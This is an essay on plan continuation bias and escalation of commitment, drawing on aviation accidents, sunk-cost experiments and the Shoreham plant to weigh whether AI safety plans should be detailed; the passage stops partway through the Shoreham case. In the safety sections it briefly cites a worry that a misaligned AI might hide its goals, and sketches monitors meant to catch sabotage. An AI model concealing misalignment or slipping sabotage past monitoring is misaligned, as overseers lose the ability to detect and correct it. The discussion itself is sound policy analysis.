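# Plan continuation bias and escalation of commitment as an argument against detailed AI safety plans

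## The two biases and the safety plans they might affect

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with an original plan when changed circumstances call for a new one. Aviation researchers study it mostly through accidents in which a crew flew on when it should have turned away. Management researchers study a closely related bias, escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a course of action after feedback that it is failing.

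Both biases bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every kind of thinking. Many people want those companies, or governments, to write detailed plans for doing this safely. But if people cling to plans, they may keep following a detailed plan long after the evidence stops supporting it, which would be a reason not to write one.

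### Misreading the situation and paying for the past

Suppose a crew is descending towards an airport near a thunderstorm that was forecast to drift north. Each new cue, such as a little more turbulence or a slightly worse wind report, fits the forecast well enough that the crew treats it as a nuisance. They fly into the storm without seeing that their plan has failed, and the fuel they have already burnt plays no part in their reasoning. Now suppose an investor has $10 million in a company whose accounts plainly show that its product is not selling. The investor understands from the accounts that the plan has failed, but puts in another $5 million because stopping would mean admitting that the first $10 million is gone.

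That first $10 million is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Writers often include sunk costs in the definition of escalation. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of whether language models share the bias, describes decision-makers who keep investing in a failing course because of what they invested before. It seems better to separate the behaviour from its explanation, since a manager may also escalate from fear of blame or an honest belief that the next instalment will turn things round. Sunk costs can also contribute to plan continuation bias, the term from aviation. In *Plan Continuation Bias*, Geraghty describes trying to deliver a workshop while ill, and attributes the pull to go on to sunk costs, social pressure and a habit of pushing through.

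An AI laboratory could show either bias. Its researchers might mistake an alarming test result for a quirk of the test, or they might accept the result and keep training because the company has already paid for the data centre. Better measurements could help with the first problem, but they would do little for a team that already believes the bad news.

### When persistence is a mistake

Carrying on is an error only when the expected value of going on is below that of stopping, counted from the present moment. Let *p* be the chance that the plan succeeds from here, *V* the value of success, *D* the damage if it fails, *c* the cost still to pay and *S* the value of the best alternative. Going on is right when

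*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c* > *S*.

The formula does not include what people have already spent. If the investor's further $5 million buys a 40% chance of a $20 million return, and failure does no other damage, continuing has an expected gain of $3 million ($8 million minus $5 million). Quitting would therefore be a mistake, even though the venture as a whole would still have an expected loss, with $15 million invested for an expected return of $8 million. If the chance of success were 20%, continuing would have an expected loss of $1 million, and the investor should stop.

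If *S* is zero and failure does no damage, the investor should go on at any chance of success above 25%. If failure would also do $100 million of harm, the chance must exceed 87.5%. So for a plan whose failure could be a catastrophe, modestly bad news may be enough to make stopping the better choice. But *S* is not zero for AI, and it can be negative. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the people behind a plan for slowing AI down warns that a pause that comes too early can leave the world worse off, with the political will spent and more computing hardware available to whoever resumes the race.

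So persistence alone does not establish a bias, since someone who dropped every plan at its first setback would finish very little. CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans* describes research by Jessica Kwong and Wong Kin-fai, who found that escalation can arise as people get better at planning. They see it as a strategy for carrying out a series of plans with some room for failure along the way.

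### What the safety plans fix and leave open

A detailed safety plan here means a developer's or government's written plan for reaching superintelligence safely that names the steps, their order, the assumptions and the people responsible. Few published documents come close to this, and those that do give detail on different parts of the plan.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024. It divides safety work into three chapters by how capable the best models are. The first two list goals such as protecting models from theft and preparing to pause. The last, on broadly superhuman AI, has no tasks, because the main problems must already be solved by then. *The Checklist* leaves most methods open, and none of it is a firm commitment. It is now a historical document and predates the first model that Anthropic released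 under the third level of its safety rules.

Google DeepMind's approach is much longer and, in one respect, more exact. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) settle on two lines of defence against an AI that works against its developers' intentions: train it well, and restrict and monitor it in case the training failed. They also state their assumptions, including that general capability will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. An observer could in principle see that assumption fail. Shah and colleagues call the approach "a roadmap rather than a solution" and leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

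Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company rules for testing new models and adding safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold. In the 2025 versions, the companies specified which capabilities to watch, mainly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and named the people or committees who must approve a release. OpenAI pledged to halt training of any model that reached its "critical" level, while Google DeepMind said only that it might put development on hold. All three left much about the safeguards unspecified. For instance, OpenAI listed robustness against users who try to trick a model into helping them as a goal, without specifying a method for achieving it.

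The most detailed of these documents comes from outside the companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released "Plan A" in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction: the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes it, the two governments would

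- trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect;
- hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s while those systems work on safety.

The plan even says where new data centres would go, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side's hardware is within the other's reach. But it leaves the safety rules almost entirely open. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, governments and outside scientists would see all AI research, and governments would ban what frightened them as they went along. The pause has no fixed end either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the arrangement would be more like the daily staff contact between wartime allies than a treaty that two parties sign before going home.

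"Detailed" is therefore a poor description of a whole document. Plan A specifies exactly where the hardware goes but is vague about what makes a model safe. The company frameworks do roughly the opposite, setting fairly precise thresholds without describing the path to superintelligence. Any bias towards persisting would presumably affect the parts that someone has already settled, so critics of detailed plans need to say which parts those are.

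### The argument against detail

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. People who have written a detailed plan carry on with it longer, once the evidence has turned against it, than people whose plan is general.
2. In the development of superintelligence, carrying on with a failing plan is very costly, perhaps beyond repair.
3. The expected cost of that extra persistence exceeds whatever the detail gains.
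4. Developers and governments should therefore keep their safety plans general.

The opening premise is that detail makes people persist with a plan longer than they would have if the plan were vaguer and they had spent the same money. Accident studies and Barry Staw's investment experiment can show that people persist, but supporting the premise also requires a comparison between detailed and vague plans.

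Safety researchers disagree about how much harm persisting with a failing plan could do. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI that had turned out misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might hide this until hiding it no longer mattered. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment blog think it unlikely that anyone will understand the problem adequately in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had. Rohin Shah, who heads such research at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that people will probably see problems coming, and can already work on the underlying ones by trial and error. A team that persists too long would have several chances to notice if Shah is right, and perhaps none if Kokotajlo is. However, a general plan would not make a hidden failure any easier to see.

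The third premise leaves a gap, because the harm from persistence may be separable from the gains from detail. If an easy measure could reduce persistence without removing detail, the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true of ordinary detailed plans.

A search found no AI authors who make this argument in full, though several come close. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2018 draft later published as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* that a team with a powerful but hard-to-align system might keep pursuing the same design instead of switching to a safer one. Critch calls this escalation of commitment and notes that software teams seem prone to it. But the team in this example is committed to a design it has built, not to a written plan.

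Tom Davidson comes closer to this argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, computing hardware keeps growing while software progress is held back. If inspection then proved unworkable, changing course would mean destroying data centres and chip factories, which Davidson expects people to be "very reluctant" to do. This is a good argument about lock-in, but the lock-in comes from the hardware. Davidson proposes instead to hold hardware fixed and advance slowly through software, which is easier to reverse, and that plan is no less specific than Plan A.

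Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime pessimist about AI, makes the prediction about behaviour most bluntly. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as expecting the research under Plan A to show that the world should back off, and people to push through regardless. Soares nonetheless praises the plan for being so concrete. Bowman, writing about Anthropic's own safety rules in *The Checklist*, warned that too much detail early on could commit the company to "needless costly busywork". His objection is that people who plan in detail too early will guess wrong about which work matters, which would hold even if they had no biases.

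### Three positions

People who favour general plans still want developers to have broad aims, a list of the main dangers and a set of methods under study, with the rest settled as results come in. Some say from experience that a detailed roadmap suits a project of about ten person-years but works poorly for a large research effort. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory and expect it to change as the field does, and they favour safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly if powerful AI arrived early. Tyler John, another reader Zvi quotes, still wanted "more nimble plans" after reading Plan A. These arguments are about uncertainty. The two biases would add another reason to keep plans general, because a team that has written little down has less to defend when the evidence changes.

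One argument for detailed plans is that their flaws are easier to find. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that most AI policy proposals stay abstract, and that this makes it hard to find on paper where they would fail. If a plan names a country for the data centres, critics can explain why that country would refuse. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, also argues in Astral Codex Ten, borrowing from the economist Milton Friedman, that political change comes in crises and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Defenders of detail can add that persistence is partly what they want. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to drop its precautions, and a plan that people find hard to abandon may keep it from doing so.

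Others would keep the detail but add conditions for reconsidering or abandoning the plan. They accept that people cling to plans, and propose to decide what counts as failure before anyone has much to lose by admitting it. The simplest device is a review clause, which requires the plan's owners to reconsider it at a stated date or event but leaves the outcome open. An abandonment condition is stricter. It names in advance a disconfirming signal, which is an observation that counts against one of the plan's assumptions, and requires the owners to end or replace the plan if they see it. For example, a laboratory might write that if testers can slip sabotage past its monitoring system more than once in a hundred attempts, it will stop training until it has a new system. Psychologists call resolutions of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" implementation intentions, or if-then plans.

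Some abandonment conditions already exist. OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt training at a stated level of danger was one on paper, and Plan A has one for the collapse of its deal. One of its authors puts the chance that the deal will collapse or seriously decay within ten years at about 50%. If it collapsed, each side would destroy the new data centres, so that any renewed race would begin from roughly the old position. Forethought doubts that either government would go through with this. The economic loss would be certain and immediate, and a government that deliberated for a few days might act too late.

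## Aviation accidents in which crews carried on with the plan

Critics who expect a laboratory or a government to stick to a failing plan can find their best-documented examples in aviation. Cockpit recorders preserve what a crew said in the last minutes of a flight, and investigators can compare that with what the weather reports and instruments showed at each moment.

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers the 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the board had investigated in depth and for which it had held the crew at least partly responsible. The board identified 302 errors, including 51 "tactical decision errors" in 25 of the accidents. The most common of these was a failure to go around (break off the landing and climb away) from an unstable approach, which is a descent to land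 that is outside set limits for speed, path, sink rate or configuration at a set height.

Two NASA researchers then looked for a pattern in those decision errors. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, found that crews commonly continued with their original plan when conditions suggested that another course would be more prudent. They proposed four reasons:

- The cues were ambiguous. Weather often worsens gradually, and a captain who diverts has to justify the cost, which is harder when the evidence is unclear.
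- Crews underestimated the risk, often because the same choice had worked before.
- Goals conflicted. Arriving on time is a sure benefit, while an accident is only a possible loss.
- Crews did not think through where the plan was leading, partly because stress leaves less room in working memory for comparing options.

Orasanu and Martin offered these as hypotheses and did not measure how much each one mattered.

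Accounts of this research often quote a figure of 75%. SKYbrary's *Continuation Bias* (2024), an article in an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, attributes it to a NASA review of 37 accidents. Orasanu and Martin give no such percentage. It seems to have started with a companion paper, also called *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, in which Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998) classed about three quarters of the decision errors as decisions to continue. The figure is therefore a share of decision errors, not of accidents. It also follows partly from a definition, because the NTSB's category of tactical decision errors explicitly included failing to change course in response to a signal and failing to heed a warning that suggested a change.

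Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes studied 19 more recent airline accidents for NASA. In *Pressing the Approach*, a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, they reported that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine. They also argued that almost any experienced pilots would have been vulnerable to similar mistakes if they had faced the same conditions and known only what the accident crews knew.

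### Little Rock and Burbank

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at 10.40 pm on 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. Fourteen minutes later, according to a NASA timeline (2009), the airline's dispatcher told the crew that there were thunderstorms to the left and right but that Little Rock was clear, and suggested that they hurry. The pilots saw on radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and concluded that they had time to land. This was an ordinary judgement, since airline crews often fly around storms and usually land at their destination.

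Over the next hour controllers reported that the wind was shifting, then gusting, and that there was heavy rain and poor visibility at the airport. The crew accepted a different runway that suited the wind better, tried a short visual approach to get down sooner, and switched to an instrument approach as the weather worsened. According to NASA's timeline, they discussed whether it was still legal to land, but not whether to continue. By then the controller was reporting gusts of up to 45 knots, and the crew had recognized that the crosswind was above their limit for a wet runway. *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes* (Rosser, 2025) recounts that the first officer later told investigators nobody had talked about delaying or diverting.

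Seconds before touchdown, rain hid the runway. "I can't see it," the captain said, and then the runway reappeared. Below 200 feet, the captain fought the crosswind while an automatic system warned twice that the aircraft was sinking too fast. The first officer thought about calling for a go-around, but if the call was made, it was too quiet for the captain to hear. The pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours, and in the rush they had forgotten to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that help the brakes work after landing. The aircraft ran off the runway at high speed and hit the approach lights at the far end, killing the captain and ten passengers.

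The evidence at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000 was less ambiguous. To space Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 from other traffic, an air traffic controller had kept it high and asked the crew to hold at least 230 knots. The Boeing 737 therefore joined its final approach too high and too fast, with a tailwind, and the captain judged that it could still lose the extra height and speed in time. Southwest's procedures called for a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the runway. At that height the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at more than three times the proper rate. The ground-proximity alarm repeatedly sounded "SINK RATE" and "PULL UP". The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was plainly doing everything possible to correct it.

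The crew touched down at 182 knots, over 40 knots above the target, on a runway of 6,032 feet. The 737 went through a blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Two passengers were seriously injured. The captain later claimed not to have known that the aircraft was going so fast. That is hard to reconcile with the cockpit recording, on which the captain asks for full flaps at about 180 knots and adds, "it won't go, I know that". Perhaps the captain knew the speed was too high for the flaps but didn't realise what it meant for stopping. Berman and Dismukes point out that no airliner display projects whether an aircraft's height and speed will let it stop on the runway, so the pilots had to estimate this from half a dozen separate cues while flying the approach.

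### How crews miss the evidence

Berman and Dismukes think the crews' expectations made them less sensitive to contrary cues, an effect called expectation bias. The crew at Little Rock expected to land before the storm arrived, so they treated each wind report as a problem to manage rather than a reason to doubt that expectation.

The cues also arrived piecemeal, which made matters worse. The weather radar pointed away from the storm for several minutes while controllers were steering the aircraft round, and it could not show the winds spreading out from the storm. To see that the storm had reached the airport, the pilots would have had to remember several cues and combine them while flying an approach. This is easy for anyone who reads the cues in a list afterwards. Safety researchers at an AI laboratory may be in a similar position to the pilots if signs that a model is misaligned turn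 up months apart, in different teams' tests, each with its own plausible explanation.

People who look carefully at the same cues can still disagree about what they mean. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, gave airline pilots two hypothetical flights that unfolded in stages and asked them to think aloud. In one, a flight already four hours late was waiting to take off in possible windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The 64% of pilots who decided to go took the changing reports of airspeed loss as a sign that the weather was improving. Those who decided to wait took the same variation as a sign that the winds were unstable. The researchers concluded that there was no single correct reading. Across both scenarios, 90% of the pilots who continued took specific precautions, such as a full-power take-off or a closer alternate airport.

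Continuing with a plan also creates work, which makes it harder for a crew to notice that they should stop. Berman and Dismukes call this snowballing workload. Pressing on at Burbank left the captain with a steep descent to manage, flaps and landing gear to extend, and another aircraft that was slow to leave the runway. Stress narrows attention, and an overloaded crew tends to react to whatever comes next and stop asking whether the approach will work. Some of this may not apply to AI, because a laboratory with a worrying test result usually has days or weeks to think, although a crisis could take that time away.

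The bias can also build up over many flights, and this slower mechanism is probably the one that carries over best to AI development. Most landings from bad approaches end safely, and Berman and Dismukes suggest that crews learn from each one, without anyone noticing, to accept a little more risk. A crash in northern Canada in December 2023 fits this pattern well. According to AVweb's *TSB Report*, an account of the official investigation, an Air Tindi crew with eight passengers made four improvised approaches to a frozen lake in blowing snow, at times below 50 feet, and then hit a hill. Everyone survived. The investigators found that plan continuation bias had played a major role, and that earlier successes in similar weather had reinforced it. SKYbrary lists a starker case from Jabalpur, India, in March 2022, when an aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Its captain had made six similar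 landings in the previous five days, and the airline's monitoring had caught none of them. A developer that releases several models despite unexplained test results, and sees no harm, could likewise come to accept more risk.

### Sunk cost or misreading

Readers can rarely tell from an accident report whether a crew misread the situation or understood it and carried on because they did not want to waste the trip. Experiments can help separate these explanations. In most of them, private pilots fly a simulator under visual flight rules, which require them to stay clear of cloud and navigate by looking outside, and the researchers then make the weather worse. If sunk cost drives the decision, pilots who meet bad weather late in the flight should press on further than those who meet it early.

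Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, found that pilots who met bad weather early in a flight flew longer into it before diverting than those who met it late, which is the opposite of what the sunk-cost account predicts. The pilots who met it early also gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Pilots with more flying experience turned back sooner. In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time*, Saxton (2008) added a financial incentive for some of the pilots. On the sunk-cost account, those pilots should have flown on longest when the weather came late, but they outlasted the others when it came early. Another simulator study, *Pilot Weather Assessment*, found that pilots tended to overestimate the height of the cloud base when visibility beneath it was good, which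 might be one way they misread the conditions.

More recent work suggests a larger role for sunk cost. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights and broke the visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. In one of the two scenarios, a coastal flight into deteriorating weather, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue. Those who continued also tolerated more risk and tended to be more active and better qualified than the rest, which seems at odds with the earlier finding that experience made pilots turn back sooner. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* describes an experiment by Wiggins and Azar in which even pilots who made better use of cues continued into worsening weather.

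Crews seem to carry on with the plan more because they misread the situation than because of sunk cost, though the latter contributes in some conditions. This conclusion is tentative because the studies are small and, as Udo-Imeh warns in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, nearly all of this work uses simulators, where nobody can die, so extrapolating from it is risky.

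### The flights that landed safely

Accident samples leave out every crew that carried on and landed without trouble. Orasanu and Martin admit in a footnote that they have no way of knowing how often this happened. The omission matters a great deal. Let *a* be the share of accident flights on which the crew continued past warning signs, and *q* the share of all comparable flights on which crews did so. Flights that continued then crashed more often than the others by a factor of

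*a*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *a*).

Crews continued with the plan in nine of Berman and Dismukes's 19 accidents. If crews continue on 5% of comparable flights, an accident is about 17 times as likely when they continue as when they break off. The ratio is about 2 if they continue on 30% of those flights, and 1, meaning no difference, if they continue on 47%. The accident files do not record the actual percentage. Even a large ratio would not prove that the crews chose badly, because that also depends on the absolute risk and the drawbacks of breaking off.

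The NTSB found that the captain and first officer were on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 accidents for which it had the information (44%). It estimated that this was true of only 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines, so new pairings seem to be over-represented in accidents. Nobody had an equivalent estimate of how often crews decide to continue on flights in general.

Some evidence comes from ordinary flights. Orasanu and colleagues cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that pilots were more likely to fly through thunderstorms, instead of around them, the closer they were to the airport. Plan continuation bias would produce this pattern. But a crew near the runway also has less of the flight left to complete, which is a legitimate reason to go on.

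Hindsight may also have biased the people who classified these decisions, because they knew how the flights had ended. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment in which experienced pilots judged decisions more harshly when they led to a bad result. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Cognitive Bias in Accident Investigation* (2016) warns investigators to distrust the thought that a crew "should have seen that coming a mile away". Rosser arguably makes this mistake by attributing the Little Rock accident to the crew's belief that it was invulnerable and the Burbank accident to hostility to authority. The main evidence for those attitudes is that the crews carried on, which is what the attitudes are supposed to explain. Berman and Dismukes reject the similar charge of complacency as a label that explains nothing.

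The accidents are still evidence of the bias, since they show that skilled people sometimes carry on past clear warnings. At Burbank, an observer could have established before the aircraft touched down that the approach was outside the airline's limits at 1,000 feet. But the accidents don't show how often this happens, or whether crews who plan in more detail do it more.

The crews usually held on to their intention to land. At Little Rock, the crew quite readily changed the runway once and the type of approach twice, but still intended to land. The most detailed written material on board, such as landing checklists and speed limits, would have slowed the crews down or stopped them if they had followed it.

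Berman and Dismukes therefore advise crews to plan more explicitly. Before the workload builds up, a crew should name the threat, how they would recognize it and what they would do about it, and then ask how they would learn that their assumptions were wrong and whether they would learn it in time. The think-aloud study offers some indirect support. In its second scenario, an approach on Christmas Eve with bad weather and an airport curfew looming, 68% of the pilots who eventually diverted had raised the possibility of diverting at the first stage, compared with 30% of those who continued. The pilots who diverted may just have been more cautious people, although only 41% of pilots were consistently cautious or consistently bold across the two scenarios, close to the 46% expected if the two choices were unrelated.

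## Experiments and cases of organizations persisting with failing projects

Managers often persist with failing projects, even though they can see the accounts and usually have months to notice the failure, where an airline crew may have only minutes. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied this persistence mainly by asking people whether to put more money into an imaginary project that is doing badly. These experiments and the histories of a few real projects form the second half of the argument for keeping safety plans general.

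### Staw's experiment

The research began with Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to act as the financial vice-president of a company whose profits were falling. The company had $10 million to spend on research in one of its two large divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students chose the division themselves, while the rest read that someone else had already chosen it.

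The students then learned how the division had done over the next five years. Half of them read that it had recovered, and half that it had declined further. They now had another $20 million to split between the two divisions as they liked. On average, they gave these sums to the division that had received the first grant:

| | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
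| Someone else had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Only the students whose own choice of division had failed gave that division more than half of the money. Staw thought they were justifying themselves. They could either accept that they had picked badly or fund the division until it recovered, whereas students who had inherited the choice had no decision of their own to defend.

The students couldn't work out what another dollar would earn in either division, so we can't tell whether $13.1 million was too much. A struggling division may well need more money than a healthy one. The $3.6 million gap between the two groups whose division did badly is better evidence of escalation, since both groups had the same information. But students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better bet, and many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. Those students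 may have given less because they had never believed in the division they inherited.

### Money already spent

In Staw's experiment the company had always spent the first $10 million, so the results can't show the effect of that spending. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, compared decisions with and without earlier spending. In their best-known question, students imagined running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. If the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would pay for the last 10%. If it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into the same idea.

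Some of the students who chose to continue thought the plane could still succeed. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with new students, those told that their company had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. It is unclear whether the higher estimate led students to continue or whether they convinced themselves of it after deciding to continue.

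Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine owning two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to eat one and throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one.

Their evidence from real purchases is weaker. They sold season tickets at a university theatre for $15 and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, buyers who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The differences were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided one, and they disappeared in the second half of the season.

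Another of their results is hard to explain by sunk cost. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they would enjoy the $50 trip more. Just over half still chose the $100 trip. But about half of a new group also chose the $100 trip when they imagined winning a radio contest that let them pick one of the two for free. Perhaps people took the price as a sign of quality.

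### How well the findings hold up

A later meta-analysis pooled 98 effect sizes from research dated between 1976 and 2013. It found that sunk costs had a moderate average effect of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50), which means the average person who has already spent money is more willing to continue than about 69% of people who have not.

The meta-analysis separated decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions to put more money into an unfinished project. The effect size was 0.58 for the first and 0.44 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time mattered more than the type of decision. People gradually stopped caring what they had paid for a ticket, but in projects the effect was larger when a long time had passed between the investments. If that holds outside experiments, a research programme that lasts years would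 be more prone to the effect. Training in economics made no significant difference in either case, and Arkes and Blumer had likewise found that students who had just covered sunk costs in class did no better on the ski question.

Individual results vary a great deal around these averages. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. In a computer game about digging for treasure on islands, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to leave it. By contrast, the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, reported in 2014 that people were keener to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket, with an effect size of about 0.3. *Sunk Cost Fallacy*, an online reference entry, adds a 2018 finding that mice and rats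 are sensitive to sunk costs and a 2021 finding that people with more capacity for reflection are less sensitive to them.

The basic effect is therefore probably real, but smaller and less dependable than the radar-plane question suggests. Even a modest change to the question weakens the effect. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, used a version in which the company had spent only half of its $10 million. Participants who read the plainest wording leaned towards stopping, rating their willingness to continue at about 42 out of 100 on average.

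Sunk cost is also only one of the proposed causes of escalation. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of many other causes and compared the theories behind them. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay sceptical of much of this literature, takes their results to mean that escalation is several different behaviours. On this reading, some people are protecting their image while others lack information or have no better option, and greater awareness of the bias would not help all of them.

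### Self-justification and early optimism

Staw's explanation has considerable support. *Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on how people respond to other people's sunk costs, explains that a failed decision threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they invest more in the hope of proving they were right. Several experiments found less escalation when someone else had made the first decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found the same effect under some conditions in a working organization. Arkes and Blumer's evidence was mixed. Fewer students would finish the radar plane when the question described somebody else's company, but 37 of 58 still would.

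The most careful test suggests that people's initial beliefs matter more than whether they made the decision themselves. In *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), 142 business students and managers read a case about launching an improved truck valve. Some made the launch decision themselves and were told that a success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who would decide. Two years later in the story, the valve had a much smaller market share than expected because of a production fault that nobody could fix. An analyst's report showed that the company would make more by selling the equipment than by continuing.

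Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch, or probably would have, 52% stayed with the valve. In an earlier study with a similar case, all 20 academic experts who saw the figures chose to stop. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to persist, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once Biyalogorsky and colleagues accounted for what participants now believed about the valve's prospects. They concluded that people gave too much weight to their early optimism when they read the bad news, whether or not they had made the launch decision.

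The experiment had only 130 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of responsibility. But its conclusion resembles that of the flight simulator studies, in which misreading the situation seemed to matter more than the distance already flown. The conclusion also makes early optimism relevant to people who only helped write a plan, or who read it and were persuaded.

### Losses and nearly finished projects

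Arkes and Blumer also explained the sunk cost effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before, which makes people gamble. Writers often call this explanation loss aversion, but strictly that term means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

An investor who has lost $10 million can put in another $5 million for a 20% chance of a $20 million return, a gamble that loses $1 million on average. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain feels as good as its square root in millions, and a loss feels twice as bad as its square root. Stopping means a certain loss of $10 million, which feels like −6.3. Going on means an 80% chance of being $15 million down and a 20% chance of being $5 million up, which averages −5.7, so the investor goes on. A newcomer who has lost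 nothing would turn the same gamble down, because it averages −2.8 for them and declining it feels like zero.

Being close to finishing a project itself makes people more willing to continue. In the radar-plane question, the company that had spent $10 million was also 90% finished, so the students may have been responding to the remaining 10% rather than to the money. In a 1990 experiment by Howard Garland, people became steadily more willing to continue as the company used up more of its budget, but the project was also getting closer to completion. Donald Conlon and Garland then varied the two separately and found that nearness to completion had a clear effect, while the sum already spent had little or none.

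Continuing a nearly finished project is often sensible, because it costs less to complete. It becomes a bias when the finished product would not be worth even the small remaining cost, as with a plane that is already inferior to a rival's. A safety programme could face the same problem if a laboratory had completed nine of ten planned tests on a new model and the ninth suggested that the testing method was unsound.

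### Reputation

Observers may also think less of people who give up on a failing project. *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making* (Umphres, 2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults on how observers judge someone who escalates. In the first experiment, participants read about the head of an airline who either did or did not invest $1 million in the radar plane. If the airline had already spent $10 million, participants rated the executive who invested as more competent than the one who stopped (*d* = 0.80), but if it had spent nothing, they rated the executive who declined as more competent.

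The pattern held for a traveller with a boring hotel film (*d* = 0.32) and for a governor deciding whether to finish a largely obsolete infrastructure project that had already cost $36 billion (*d* = 0.72). In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real 20-cent bonus to the decision-maker, a fictitious partner they believed was real. They gave 26% more to those who carried on, and 20% more in the replication. The amounts were small, roughly seven cents versus five.

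The fourth experiment also weakens the explanation that observers were rewarding consistency with an earlier choice, because the decision-maker had taken over only after someone else had spent the money. Observers may just have agreed with the decision, since plenty of people would finish the plane themselves. Either way, a manager who expects this reaction has a selfish reason to continue even after recognizing that the project has failed. In another essay, Umphres found that observers also trusted people who escalated more than those who didn't, and that the people who escalated were somewhat more trustworthy.

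The chief executive of an AI company might face a similar audience. Investors and staff who have heard for years about one approach to safety could see a change of course as a sign of incompetence. But safety researchers and regulators might think better of someone who stopped. Also, none of the projects being judged in these experiments could hurt other people.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Experiments usually isolate one cause of escalation and last less than an hour. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) analyses the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where several causes drove escalation one after another over more than twenty years.

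The Long Island Lighting Company had good reasons to build a nuclear plant when it announced the project in 1966. Demand for electricity was growing quickly, and the federal government was promoting nuclear power. The company expected to spend about $75 million and open the plant in 1973. But it soon decided on a larger reactor, and local opponents prolonged the hearings, so full construction began only around the planned opening date.

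During the 1970s the economic case weakened as safety rules changed, labour and materials became more expensive, and demand grew more slowly than the company had forecast. By the end of the decade the expected cost was nearly $2 billion. Ross and Staw think psychological and social causes had become important by then. The executives had defended the plant in public for years, and they tended to treat each overrun as the last. Stopping would have meant telling customers and shareholders that the critics had been right.

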